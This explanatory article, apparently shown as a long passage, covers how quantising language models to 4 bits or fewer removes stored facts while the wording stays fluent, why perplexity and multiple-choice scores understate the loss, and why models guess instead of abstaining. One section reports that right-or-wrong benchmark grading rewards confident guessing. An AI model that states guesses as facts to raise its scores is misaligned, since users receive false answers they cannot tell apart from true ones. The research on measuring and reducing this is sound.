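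| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.3% | 78.2–78.3% | 76.7–76.8% |

Quantising to 4 bits lowered accuracy by 1 to 3.2 percentage points, except in the 14-billion-parameter build that fell to 25.2%. The losses were largest for types of fact on which the model was not already highly accurate, as one would expect if quantisation first changes the answers that the model only narrowly preferred to the alternatives.

This build's 25.2% may reflect the prompts used in the completion test rather than a loss of two-thirds of its facts. On another set of factual questions in the same paper, it scored 32.2% on one type and 45.2% on another, compared with 35.2% and 40.5% for the full-precision model. A model that had lost most of its knowledge would be unlikely to score so well. Even if the prompts were the cause, a user with similar prompts would get the same wrong answers.

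### Answers lost behind a stable score

A small drop in accuracy can hide a much larger change in which questions the model gets right, because

accuracy after = accuracy before − answers lost + answers gained.

In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) tested four models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters on 2,000 trivia questions, without search. At their best 4-bit settings, the models each lost between 139 and 164 of their right answers and gained between 44 and 58 new ones. Losses and gains should have been closer if rounding had only made the answers more random. Different 4-bit settings of the same model also tended to lose right answers to the same questions.

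These tests rounded the activations, the intermediate values that pass through a model, whereas most downloadable builds mainly compress the weights. Also rounding the weights to 4 bits lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, one of the two question sets, by about another 2 to 7 percentage points, with the largest additional drop in Llama 3.2 3B, a common choice for phones.

Zhou and colleagues counted the facts that models lost when only their weights were rounded. With 4-bit GPTQ, Qwen3-8B lost 497 of the 4,055 facts it had recalled at 16 bits, or 12%. Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B lost about the same share, but Llama 3.1 8B lost 2,116 of 7,777, or 27%.

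In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) got a similar result for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They used PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions built from Wikidata, and counted a response as correct if it contained an accepted answer. Of the questions that the original had answered correctly, the 4-bit GPTQ version got 22.3% wrong. The share was 53.0% at 3 bits and 97.3% at 2 bits.

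This GPTQ version was probably worse than a typical 4-bit download. It raised perplexity by 19%, from 7.13 to 8.45, while the AWQ version in the same study raised it by 6%. Kurt's Q4_K_M build of Llama 3.1 8B raised it by only 3%, though on a different test set-up. The 22.3% figure therefore shows how much a 4-bit build can lose, but may overstate what most of them do lose. Some of the lost answers may also have been so uncertain that rewording the question would have changed them too.

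Wu and colleagues also measured the model's confidence in its new wrong answers. They took the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities and rescaled it on a separate fifth of the questions to match how often answers were right. Under 4-bit GPTQ, the median confidence in the newly wrong answers was 0.50 for the least popular subjects, 0.56 for the middle group and 0.60 for the most popular. Answers with a confidence of 0.60 are normally right about 60% of the time, yet the original model was right on only 26% of PopQA questions overall. The new errors therefore had confidence scores similar to those of some of the model's better answers. Confidence fell close to zero only at 2 bits, where the model got almost everything wrong.

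Perplexity is a poor guide to the size of these losses. In Sathyanarayanan and Xu's tests, it rose by 6% to 16% at the best settings, while accuracy on trivia fell by 10% to 23% of its original level. It ranked 33 of 34 pairs of settings in the right order. But when the researchers replaced the rounding errors in Llama 3.2 3B with random noise of equal strength, perplexity hardly changed (8.94 against 8.84), while lost answers rose from 227 to 506 out of 777. A user can reasonably use perplexity to choose between two builds of a model, but not to estimate how many facts either one has lost.

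### Multiple choice and free recall

*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) concludes that compression largely preserves factual recall. Its 4-bit GPTQ version of Llama 3.1 8B kept 99.9% of the original's average score on knowledge tests. On MMLU, it scored 61.36%, compared with 61.38% for the original. This seems hard to reconcile with a loss of more than a fifth of previously correct answers in the same model.

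Much of the difference comes from the type of question. The knowledge tests in *UNICOMP* are multiple choice, so the model only has to rank the right answer above a few listed alternatives. In free recall, it must rank the right answer above every other continuation. If rounding pushes the right answer from first place to fourth, the model will get the open question wrong, but it will still pick the right option if the three answers now ranked higher are not on the list. Zhou and colleagues found that the right answer usually stays near the top at 4 bits, so a multiple-choice test can miss the damage.

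The scores in *UNICOMP* are also net figures, so gains can offset losses. Two of the three knowledge tests in its main results, ARC and HellaSwag, cover school science and everyday common sense, where a model can often reason its way to an answer. Open questions are a better test of whether a build can still supply names and dates.

Quantisation reduced accuracy more on long calculations than on multiple-choice knowledge questions. With the same GPTQ version, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell from 30.2% to 19.8%. A worked solution contains many steps, and a single changed token can make the rest wrong.

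### Popular and rare facts

Migdał found that models lost obscure facts first, but Wu and colleagues found that models lost a larger share of their original accuracy on questions about popular subjects. In 104 of 105 combinations of model and compression setting, models kept a larger share of their accuracy on the least popular third of PopQA subjects than on the test as a whole. In most cases, accuracy was still highest on popular subjects, because it had been much higher there before compression.

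Most of those 105 combinations provide little evidence about quantisation, because 69 of them used pruned models, from which researchers had removed weights or whole layers. Under 4-bit GPTQ, AWQ and a similar method called OmniQuant, no popularity group differed from the overall result by more than 5.3 percentage points. The pattern was also weaker on a second question set, Head-to-Tail, where popular subjects had the higher rate of lost answers in only 48 of the 105 combinations.

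The studies also define popularity differently. PopQA ranks questions by how many people visit the subject's Wikipedia page, but famous subjects have obscure facts too. Li's tiers depend on which models can answer the question, so they come closer to measuring how well known the fact itself is. PopQA also includes questions about people's occupations and the genres of works, whose answers a model can sometimes guess from a name or title. Such guesses may make up a larger share of the right answers about obscure subjects, and they do not depend on a stored fact that rounding could damage.

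For each of four models, Sathyanarayanan and Xu sorted the facts it knew by how many of the other three also knew them. At the best 4-bit settings, the models lost 43% to 51% of the facts that none of the others knew. Of the facts that all the others knew, three models lost 6% to 9% and Qwen3-1.7B lost 19%. Two other comparisons are consistent with this pattern. In *ACE-Compression*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that compressed models kept broad academic knowledge better than specialised knowledge about people and characters, though the gap was modest under quantisation. Singh and colleagues describe an earlier study of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models in which quantisation hurt most where the original model was already unreliable.

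This evidence suggests that quantisation does more damage to rarely known facts, even if the popularity of the subject makes little difference at 4 bits. Narrow leads may not be the full explanation. In Sathyanarayanan and Xu's data, each additional model that got a fact right roughly halved the odds of losing it, while the probability the model itself had assigned to the right answer added almost nothing to the prediction of loss. Perhaps a fact that appears often in training text is supported by many different weights, so errors in some of them matter less.

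### Why 4 bits looks worse in controlled experiments

In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies, rounding to 4 bits removed about 65% of a model's capacity to store facts. But working builds of Qwen2.5 had a net loss of at most about 5% of their right answers. One reason for the difference is that the experimental models already held as many facts as they could, and at least two other reasons are likely.

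The experiments measured capacity from probabilities, whereas a quiz counts only the answer the model gives. In the rounding example, the probability of the right answer with the wide lead fell from 66% to 64%. The quiz score would stay the same, but the measured capacity would fall slightly. Over millions of facts, such losses can remove much of the measured capacity before many answers change.

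The invented facts were also unusually fragile, because nothing else in the text could help the model recover a random birth date. Real-world facts are connected, so what a model has learned about Russian opera may still help it recover a composer's name it has partly lost. Quizzes also tend to ask about facts that many models know, and those facts survive rounding best.

*Bits and Memories* (2026) reports that a 4-bit version of a model with 410 million parameters lost nearly three-quarters of the training passages that the original could recite word for word. On average, it reproduced about 12 of 32 tokens correctly before its first mistake, down from 28. Perplexity also rose by about 70%, so quantisation harmed the model's general text prediction as well as its recall.

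Quantising a model after training may also do more damage the longer the model has trained. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), a paper on training models at 4 bits, cites two studies that found this. The finding fits the idea that models storing more information in their weights have less room for error. If developers keep training small models on more text, the damage measured in older models at 4 bits may understate the damage in newer ones.

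### A larger model at 4 bits or a smaller one at 16

In tests by Wang and colleagues and by Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, the gain from choosing a larger model outweighed the loss from rounding it to 4 bits. The sizes below are for the weights alone, at exactly 16 or 4 bits each:

| Test | Smaller model at 16 bits | Larger model at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Free recall | Qwen2.5-7B, 14 GB: 63.3% | Qwen2.5-32B, 16 GB: 70.5–71.5% |
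| MMLU | Llama 3.2 3B, 6 GB: 59.6% | Llama 3.1 8B, 4 GB: 66.1–66.9% |
| MMLU | Llama 3.2 1B, 2 GB: 45.4% | Llama 3.2 3B, 1.5 GB: 57.9–58.9% |

Migdał's results agree, as the 4-bit builds of Qwen3.6 27B scored above the general trend for models with files of the same size. On Li's trend line, going from 8 billion to 27 billion parameters adds about 8 percentage points, and a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up slightly less space than an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. However, Lee and colleagues found that larger quantised models did not reliably outperform smaller ones in tests of following instructions and avoiding common misconceptions.

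The advantage becomes less certain below 4 bits. Migdał found that accuracy then fell faster than it would from choosing a smaller model, presumably because a small model's weights are optimised directly, while rounding only approximates weights optimised at higher precision. Davidsson and Nugues found that Llama 3 70B scored 55.3% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, in its Q8_0 build and 38.8% in its Q2_K build. The Q2_K build of Phi-3 Mini, which has about 4 billion parameters, averaged 2.6% over three tests, while the higher-precision builds all scored above 10%.

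Very small models also lose more accuracy at 4 bits. Lee and colleagues found that 4-bit GPTQ lowered the MMLU score of Llama 3.2 1B by 5.2 points, compared with 1.7 points for the 3B version and 0.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. In *Revisiting Pruning vs Quantization for Small Language Models*, Zhou, Kurz and Zhao (2025) tested six models with 0.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and recommend AWQ for models of this size.

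By a rough estimate from these figures, model size explains more than four-fifths of the knowledge gap in two comparisons that use sound 4-bit builds, and rounding explains the rest. On Wang and colleagues' test, the best 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 17.5 points below the full-precision 72-billion-parameter model, with 15 points due to size and 2.5 to rounding. On MMLU, a 4-bit Llama 3.2 1B scored 42 points below the full-precision Llama 3.3 70B, with about 37 points due to size and 5 to rounding. Rounding could account for a larger share when phone-sized models answer open questions, where Sathyanarayanan and Xu found losses of up to 7 points from adding 4-bit weights.

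Most of the false answers a user gets from a 4-bit model would probably have been false without quantisation too. The 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B missed 3,809 of 9,696 queries, while the full-precision version missed 3,563. This does not hold at 2 bits, where rounding alone can lower a model's score by as many points as a tenfold cut in size.

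## Why the text stays fluent when the fact is gone

A quantised model that has lost a fact usually still writes correct English. Almost every sentence in its training text follows the rules of English, and thousands of encyclopedia entries introduce a founding date in nearly the same words. The founding date of one small museum, however, may appear only a few times. Training therefore gives the model much more practice at writing this kind of sentence than at filling in the right date.

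### The same sentence from two models

The table shows invented probabilities for the next token after "The museum was founded in", where the right year is 1887, for a model that stores the year and one that does not. For simplicity, each year is one token, although many models split a year into several.

| Next token | Model that stores the year | Model that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1887 (right) | 90% | 1.2% |
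| 1905 | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| 1890 | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| All other years | 6.2% | 91.8% |
| Anything that is not a year | 3% | 3% |

Both models give 97% of the probability to years, because years usually follow these words. The first model puts nearly all of it on 1887, while the second spreads it over years that would be plausible for many museums.

The program must then pick a token. If it always takes the most probable one, the first model's sentence ends with 1887 and the second's with 1905. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, the second model gives the right year about once in 83 attempts. Either way, the reader gets a complete, confident-sounding sentence that doesn't show whether the year had a probability of 90% or 2%.

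Models learn the general pattern before the individual facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) adapted a method from Allen-Zhu and Li to train small models on biographies of invented people. The models first learned how common each value was across the population, so they could complete a sentence with a plausible city or university. Their recall of facts about individual people then stayed near zero for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. During that period, they behaved like the second model in the table.

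A model without the fact sometimes spreads its probability less evenly than this. As soon as the models in this experiment began to recall people from their training text, they also made overconfident predictions about people they had never seen, though they were still less confident about them than about the people they had seen. A real model might therefore give a wrong founding year a probability of 40% instead of 2%, and someone reading the probabilities might mistake that year for a stored fact.

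### Why rounding changes the year before the grammar

Quantisation can turn the first kind of model into something closer to the second. Suppose a model stores the year only weakly, with 30% on 1887, 25% on 1905 and 1% on the likeliest word that is not a year. Before the model converts its scores into probabilities, the lead of one token over another is the logarithm of the ratio between them:

1887 over 1905: ln(30 / 25) = 0.18

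1887 over the likeliest other word: ln(30 / 1) = 3.4

A rounding error of 0.2 in favour of 1905 changes the year, but the error would have to be 17 times larger to put something other than a year in the sentence.

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in seven ways, including random noise, pruning and GPTQ, and tested them on 16 short-answer tasks. In every model, tasks on which the right answer had a narrow lead before the damage failed earlier, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.73.

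Rare answers also failed first. The researchers counted how often each answer appeared in Dolma, an open collection of training text with 2.6 trillion tokens. Among the capitals a model had originally named correctly, those that appeared more often together with their country survived more of the damage (median correlation 0.42). When the researchers adjusted the capital's frequency and the country's frequency for each other, only the capital's still mattered. This may explain why Wu and colleagues, who sorted questions by the popularity of the subject, found no extra loss on questions about obscure subjects.

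When a damaged model named the wrong capital, the wrong name was more common than the correct one in 62% to 100% of cases. Such errors are hard to spot because the model replaces an obscure capital with a familiar one without changing the rest of the answer.

Some formats are fragile, however, because one wrong token can break an exact template, while ordinary prose has many acceptable wordings. When Wang and Bagci asked for the answer alone, only 0.2% of errors at moderate damage broke the requested format. When they asked the model to write the answer twice, separated by a comma, 83% of errors broke the format, though most of those responses still contained the right answer. Damaged models also often made formatting mistakes when calling a software function, even when they chose the right function and inputs.

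These results cover short answers, and under GPTQ the order in which tasks failed varied between models. Ning and colleagues found a similar split in longer answers to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Compressed models still wrote answers that resembled the reference answers, even when they had become worse at choosing the true option from a list. This gap was small under 4-bit quantisation and larger under pruning.

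### Using a rare word and defining it

Singh and colleagues designed *Saying, Not Knowing* to measure the difference between writing a word and knowing its meaning. They tested 27 models from 13 families, with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters, at a range of precisions. The test used 429 rare English words, such as "pusillanimous", "gasconade" and "recondite".

Each model got two prompts, one to write three sentences that included a given word without defining it, and one to define the word in one sentence. A program marked the sentences by checking whether the word appeared, and the definition by looking for any of about seven accepted synonyms or phrases.

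At Q2_K, the results fell into three groups:

- **Collapse.** Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-3 and Phi-3.5 lost more than 97% of their original score on both tasks. Qwen2.5-3B produced only strings of digits and fragments of mixed scripts.
- **Lost meanings.** All seven models below 2 billion parameters with a Q2_K file lost between 20% and 67% of their correct definitions. Five of them lost less than 9% of their score for using the words, or none of it.
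- **Mostly intact.** Fifteen models with 2.6 billion parameters or more lost at most 14% of their definitions.

Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, did not fit this pattern by size. It lost 43% of its definitions and 37% of its score for using the words. The scores below show how different the outcomes were, even within one family:

| Model | Used the word, 16-bit → Q2_K | Defined the word, 16-bit → Q2_K |
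|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 91% → 89% | 84% → 48% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89% → 58% | 82% → 32% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96% → 92% | 89% → 77% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78% → 53% | 87% → 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92% → 0% | 89% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% → 91% | 90% → 87% |

The Q2_K version of Granite-4.0-H-1B labelled "dirge" a possible misspelling of "dire", but still used the word in every sentence it wrote for the first task. One began "We decided to take a dirge through Europe", and in another run a doctor prescribed a dirge for a patient. Both sentences are grammatical, and a reader who didn't know the word might well accept them.

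Both sentences passed the first task, which required little because the prompt supplied the word and the program did not check whether the model used it sensibly. Defining a word is harder, so one might expect any damage to lower the definition score more.

To test this explanation, Singh and colleagues compared rare and common words on the definition task alone. Granite-4.0-H-1B lost 44% of its definitions of rare words and 12% of its definitions of common words, though the loss for common words was not statistically significant. LFM2-700M lost 42% for rare words and none for common words. Even among the rare words it had originally defined correctly, Granite-4.0-H-1B lost 57% of the rarest third and 37% of the least rare third. Six of the seven models below 2 billion parameters showed the same tendency, so the difficulty of the task cannot fully explain the results.

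The researchers suggest that the K-quant format contributes. It gives more bits to the parts of the model that convert tokens to and from numbers, which may be enough for repeating a supplied word. Defining the word depends more on the layers in between, which the format compresses more. They did not examine the weights, so this is a hypothesis.

### What the definition test leaves open

The severe losses occur at 2 bits, well below the precision of the usual download. At Q4_K_M, none of the main models with at least 1 billion parameters lost a statistically significant share of definitions, though a second build of Llama 3.2 1B, from Unsloth, lost 5%. Two of the three models below 1 billion parameters lost more, with Qwen2.5-0.5B losing 7.6% and Granite-4.0-H-350M losing 12.5%.

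Some models lost many correct definitions at 3 bits. Qwen2.5-3B still wrote fluent English at Q3_K_M, but its correct definitions fell from 89% to 47%. Granite-4.0-H-350M lost 47% of its rare definitions at the same precision, with almost no change in common ones.

Word meanings also differ from encyclopaedic facts. A definition can be worded correctly in many ways, and parts of a word may hint at its meaning, whereas a founding year has one correct answer that the museum's name rarely reveals. The good result at Q4_K_M therefore does not show that dates and names survive equally well. Zhou and colleagues found that models quantised with 4-bit GPTQ, a different method, lost 12% to 27% of the facts they had originally recalled.

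Scoring was another source of error, because the program sometimes accepted wrong definitions, and did so more often at Q2_K. Singh and colleagues had another language model grade all of the roughly 98,000 definitions without telling it which build had written them. Using its grades changed none of the losses in the models below 2 billion parameters by more than 8 percentage points. A human reviewer agreed with this second grader on 62 of 65 definitions.

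### Why perplexity can miss lost knowledge

Perplexity has much the same blind spot as a reader who judges an answer by its wording. A lost fact does raise it, but usually very little. Suppose one token in 500 carries a rare fact, and quantisation cuts the probability of each of these tokens from 90% to 1% without affecting any others. Perplexity is then multiplied by

exp( ln(0.90 / 0.01) / 500 ) = 1.009.

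Perplexity rises by only 0.9%, although the model has lost every rare fact in the text. Reducing every token's probability by a hundredth of its value, for example from 50% to 49.5%, raises perplexity by about 1% and may not change any answers.

Gains on some tokens can also cancel out losses on others. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) points out that random errors in the log-probabilities leave perplexity unchanged if they average zero, no matter how many individual predictions they spoil.

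Singh and colleagues measured perplexity on Wikipedia text for some of the same builds:

| Q2_K build | Perplexity, 16-bit → Q2_K | Increase | Definitions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.71 → 11.16 | 44.7% | 3.6% |
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 11.80 → 17.42 | 47.6% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (Unsloth) | 15.14 → 29.34 | 93.7% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (Ollama) | 15.14 → 39.07 | 158.0% | 61.1% |

Perplexity rose by almost the same amount in the first two builds, but one lost 12 times as large a share of its definitions as the other. The second and third builds lost the same share of definitions, although perplexity rose twice as much in one as in the other. A user who accepted any build whose perplexity rose by less than 50% would have accepted both Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-4.0-H-1B.

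Perplexity still carries some information. Across nine builds, those with larger increases in perplexity generally lost more definitions, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The collapse of the Qwen2.5-3B build was clear from its perplexity, which rose from 9 to 21,797. Of the two Llama 3.2 1B builds, the worse one also had the higher perplexity.

Perplexity does not always rank builds correctly, though. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed models on financial tasks, perplexity ranked the compression methods correctly for text classification but not for numerical questions. GPTQ had better perplexity than AWQ but gave worse numerical answers. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) found that the correlation between perplexity and accuracy under compression ranged from 0.77 on HellaSwag to 0.20 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

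The correlation between perplexity and accuracy can be weak because perplexity depends on how probable the actual text is, while the model's answer depends on which option is most probable. If the probability of the right answer falls from 60% to 30% and that of the most likely wrong one falls from 20% to 10%, perplexity gets worse but the answer stays right. If the right answer falls from 40% to 38% while a wrong one rises from 39% to 41%, perplexity barely changes but the answer becomes wrong.

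*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general limit for standard transformers. If such a model predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, it must predict some other sequence wrongly despite very low perplexity. The proof does not show how often this happens with quantised models or with questions people actually ask.

*Compressing LLMs* (2023) introduced a set of knowledge-heavy tests because compressed models with similar perplexity could have different abilities. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* recommends also reporting the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which closely tracked factual scores in Migdał's tests of one Qwen model. It may not work as well across different models. Wang and Bagci tried to use signals that need no answer key, including this divergence and the increase in prediction error on a fixed text, to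 predict how much accuracy a model had lost. They fitted each signal on seven models and tested it on the eighth, and none explained more than 38% of the variation in accuracy loss. Checking a build's knowledge therefore requires questions with known answers.

### What a reader can tell from the wording

Garbled text, such as the digits from Qwen2.5-3B, is good evidence that a build is broken. Fluent text makes a complete collapse unlikely, but it is weak evidence that a particular name or date is right. An answer of the right type is no better evidence, because both models in the museum example would give a year.

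Some programs display token probabilities, which give more information than the wording but can also mislead. Wang and Bagci found that confidence fell more slowly than accuracy as damage increased. In an extreme case from Wu and colleagues, a 2-bit OmniQuant version of Llama 3.1 8B answered fewer than 2% of PopQA questions correctly, yet its median confidence in the answers that quantisation had made wrong was still around 0.4.

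Asking the same question several times can help show whether the model stores the fact, if the program picks tokens at random. In the museum example, the model that stores the year would give 1887 about nine times in ten, while the other would give a different year almost every time. An answer that keeps changing is therefore probably a guess. A stable answer is weaker evidence that the model stores the fact, because an overconfident model can repeat the same wrong year, and a program that always picks the most probable token will normally repeat its answer even if the model doesn't store the fact.

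## Why the model guesses instead of saying it does not know

A model that does not store a museum's founding year could say "I don't know", but the model in the museum example put 97% of the probability on years instead. Missing knowledge explains why such an answer is usually wrong, but not why the model gives one. To explain that, researchers have looked at how developers train and test models.

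### Errors that come from learning to predict text

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that pretraining leads models to make false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true.

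Their proof links writing true statements to the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is true. Anyone can turn a model into a judge by calling a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and false otherwise. The proof sets this threshold at 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. It then tests the judge on a mixture of half true statements and half randomly chosen false ones. For any model,

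err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's statements that are false, err_judge is the share of statements the judge gets wrong, and |V| is the number of valid statements. δ measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

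Take a person whose birthday never appeared in the training text. One date is right and 364 are wrong, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. The threshold is 1/364, which is slightly higher, so the judge calls every date false. It is correct about the wrong dates but mistaken about the right one, which makes up half the test, so err_judge is 50%. No date passes the threshold, so δ is zero, and

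err ≥ 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0 = 99.7%.

This matches the 364-in-365 chance that a random date is wrong. Spelling, by contrast, follows patterns a model can learn, so the judge makes few mistakes and the formula allows a low error rate.

The formula applies whatever causes the judge's mistakes. A small model may have read a birthday many times without storing it, and a quantised model may have lost one that the original could recall. If either model spreads its probability over all the dates, it will make the same kind of error as a model that never saw the birthday.

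### The singleton rate

To estimate how often a model will face a question whose answer it has never seen, Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate:

sr = number of facts that appear exactly once / total number of examples.

Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 100 million times. Eight million well-known people have ten mentions each, and 20 million other people have one each. The singleton rate is 20 million divided by 100 million, or 20%.

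If one of these mentions were deleted at random before training, there would be a 20% chance that it was the only mention of that person's birthday, in which case the remaining text would not contain the answer. By the same reasoning, a new birthday question drawn from the same source has about a 20% chance of being about someone whose birthday is not in the training text. This way of estimating what a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing.

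For N examples with 364 wrong answers each, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

With 100 million examples and δ at zero, the error rate is at least 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or about 18%. A calibrated model can provably achieve a rate of about 20%, so this lower bound is fairly tight.

The result assumes that birthdays follow no pattern and that people ask about them as often as the training text mentions them. It also gives only a lower limit on the error rate. Country capitals appear many times in the training text, so their singleton rate is close to zero, and so is the limit. A small model can still get some capitals wrong, because it may not store a fact even when the text repeats it.

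Hallucination is avoidable under both formulas. A program that used a fixed table of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never state a falsehood. Its δ would be large, because it would say "I don't know" far more often than the training text does. Pretraining discourages such answers because people rarely publish text saying that they don't know a fact, such as someone's birthday. Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but models still guess after it.

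### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unsure the model is. For example, a random guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point.

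"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its grading guide suggests that an honest "I don't know" might score lower than an answer rated fair that contains false statements.

A companion article, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy alone, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

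As an alternative, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target in the question. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a target of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) If a model is 40% sure of an answer, its expected score from giving it is

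0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4.

It should therefore abstain and take the zero. The two scoring rules compare as follows:

| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering, right-or-wrong grading | Expected score for answering, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −1.40 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Right-or-wrong grading favours answering in every row. With the penalty, answering beats abstaining only above 75%.

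The later journal version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues' *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tests how scoring affects whether a simple safeguard looks worthwhile. The model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. On SimpleQA, the reported scores imply that this cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28% of questions to 9%, and GPT-5's from 44% to 14%. But it also cut their accuracy from 71% to 61% and from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard.

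When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the prompt, the safeguard raised the scores of all four models at every penalty. With no penalty, they had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, and this helped too. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the prompt stated the penalty, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

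These results show that accuracy scores can discourage caution, but not how much of the guessing in released models comes from such scores, because the experiment did not train models under different scoring rules. The 2025 paper also reproduces OpenAI's data showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. That fits the argument, but post-training also changes many other things.

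The proposal also has a practical weakness, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, because people rarely state a confidence target when they ask a question. A model could learn to abstain when a test includes a stated penalty and still guess in ordinary conversation. Search does not remove the incentive to guess, since a guess still scores better than an abstention whenever a search fails to settle the answer.

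### Whether a small model can know its limits

According to an OpenAI article, small models do not have to guess more than large ones. For example, a model that knows no Māori can say "I don't know" when asked a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to work out how confident to be. The article adds that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate.

This example shows that a model can abstain without storing many facts, but it is an unusually easy case. A small model rarely knows nothing about a whole subject. Gemma 3 4B, for example, stored many of the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, but directly recalled only about a quarter of those it stored. So for many questions, a small model is closer to the one that knows a little Māori.

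Researchers also dispute whether any model could avoid hallucination. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that it is mathematically inevitable. In one proof, they list all possible models and all possible questions, then define the right answer to each question as something other than the answer from the model at the same position in its list, so every model is wrong at least once. Another proof relies on the fact that no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop.

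The disagreement with Kalai and colleagues is largely about what counts as an error. The first proof treats any output that differs from the defined answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know". If hallucination means stating a falsehood, a model can avoid it by abstaining, though it then answers fewer questions. The two groups largely agree about stored knowledge. Mohsin and colleagues also argue that a model of limited size cannot hold an unlimited number of arbitrary facts, and they too criticise grading that treats uncertainty as a wrong answer.

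### Signs of an unanswerable question inside the model

A model can abstain at the right moments only if something in its calculations distinguishes questions it should answer from those it should not. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks for such a signal in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. The models were tested on answerable and unanswerable questions from three sets. KUQ includes questions to which nobody has a definite answer, while SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue supply text that sometimes lacks the information needed.

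The researchers first listed the tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as the opening of "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence". Just before the model produced its first token, they calculated

margin = highest score of any other token − highest score of any abstention token.

A margin of zero or more favours answering, and a negative margin favours abstaining. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25. These scores are logarithmic, so its most likely answering token was about 26 times as probable as its most likely abstaining token. The sign of the margin matched whether the models then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

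The margin tended to be lower for unanswerable questions. The researchers measured this separation with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The average was 0.811, ranging from 0.640 for Llama 3.2 3B on SQuAD 2.0 to 0.913 for Qwen 3.5 9B on MuSiQue. In all five families, the larger model had the higher average, which is some evidence against the idea that small models recognise their limits more easily.

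Despite this signal, the models preferred to answer 27% of the unanswerable questions. The share ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. They also preferred to abstain on about 32% of the answerable questions, so making them more cautious on all questions would have lost many correct answers.

To find which parts of a model drive the choice between answering and abstaining, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and feed-forward block, the two main kinds of component in a transformer. They trained the gates to widen the gap between answerable and unanswerable questions, then identified the components whose gates resisted pressure to open or close. A median of 5% of components mattered. Those that favoured answering were generally concentrated in earlier layers. Those that favoured abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the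 preference for answering.

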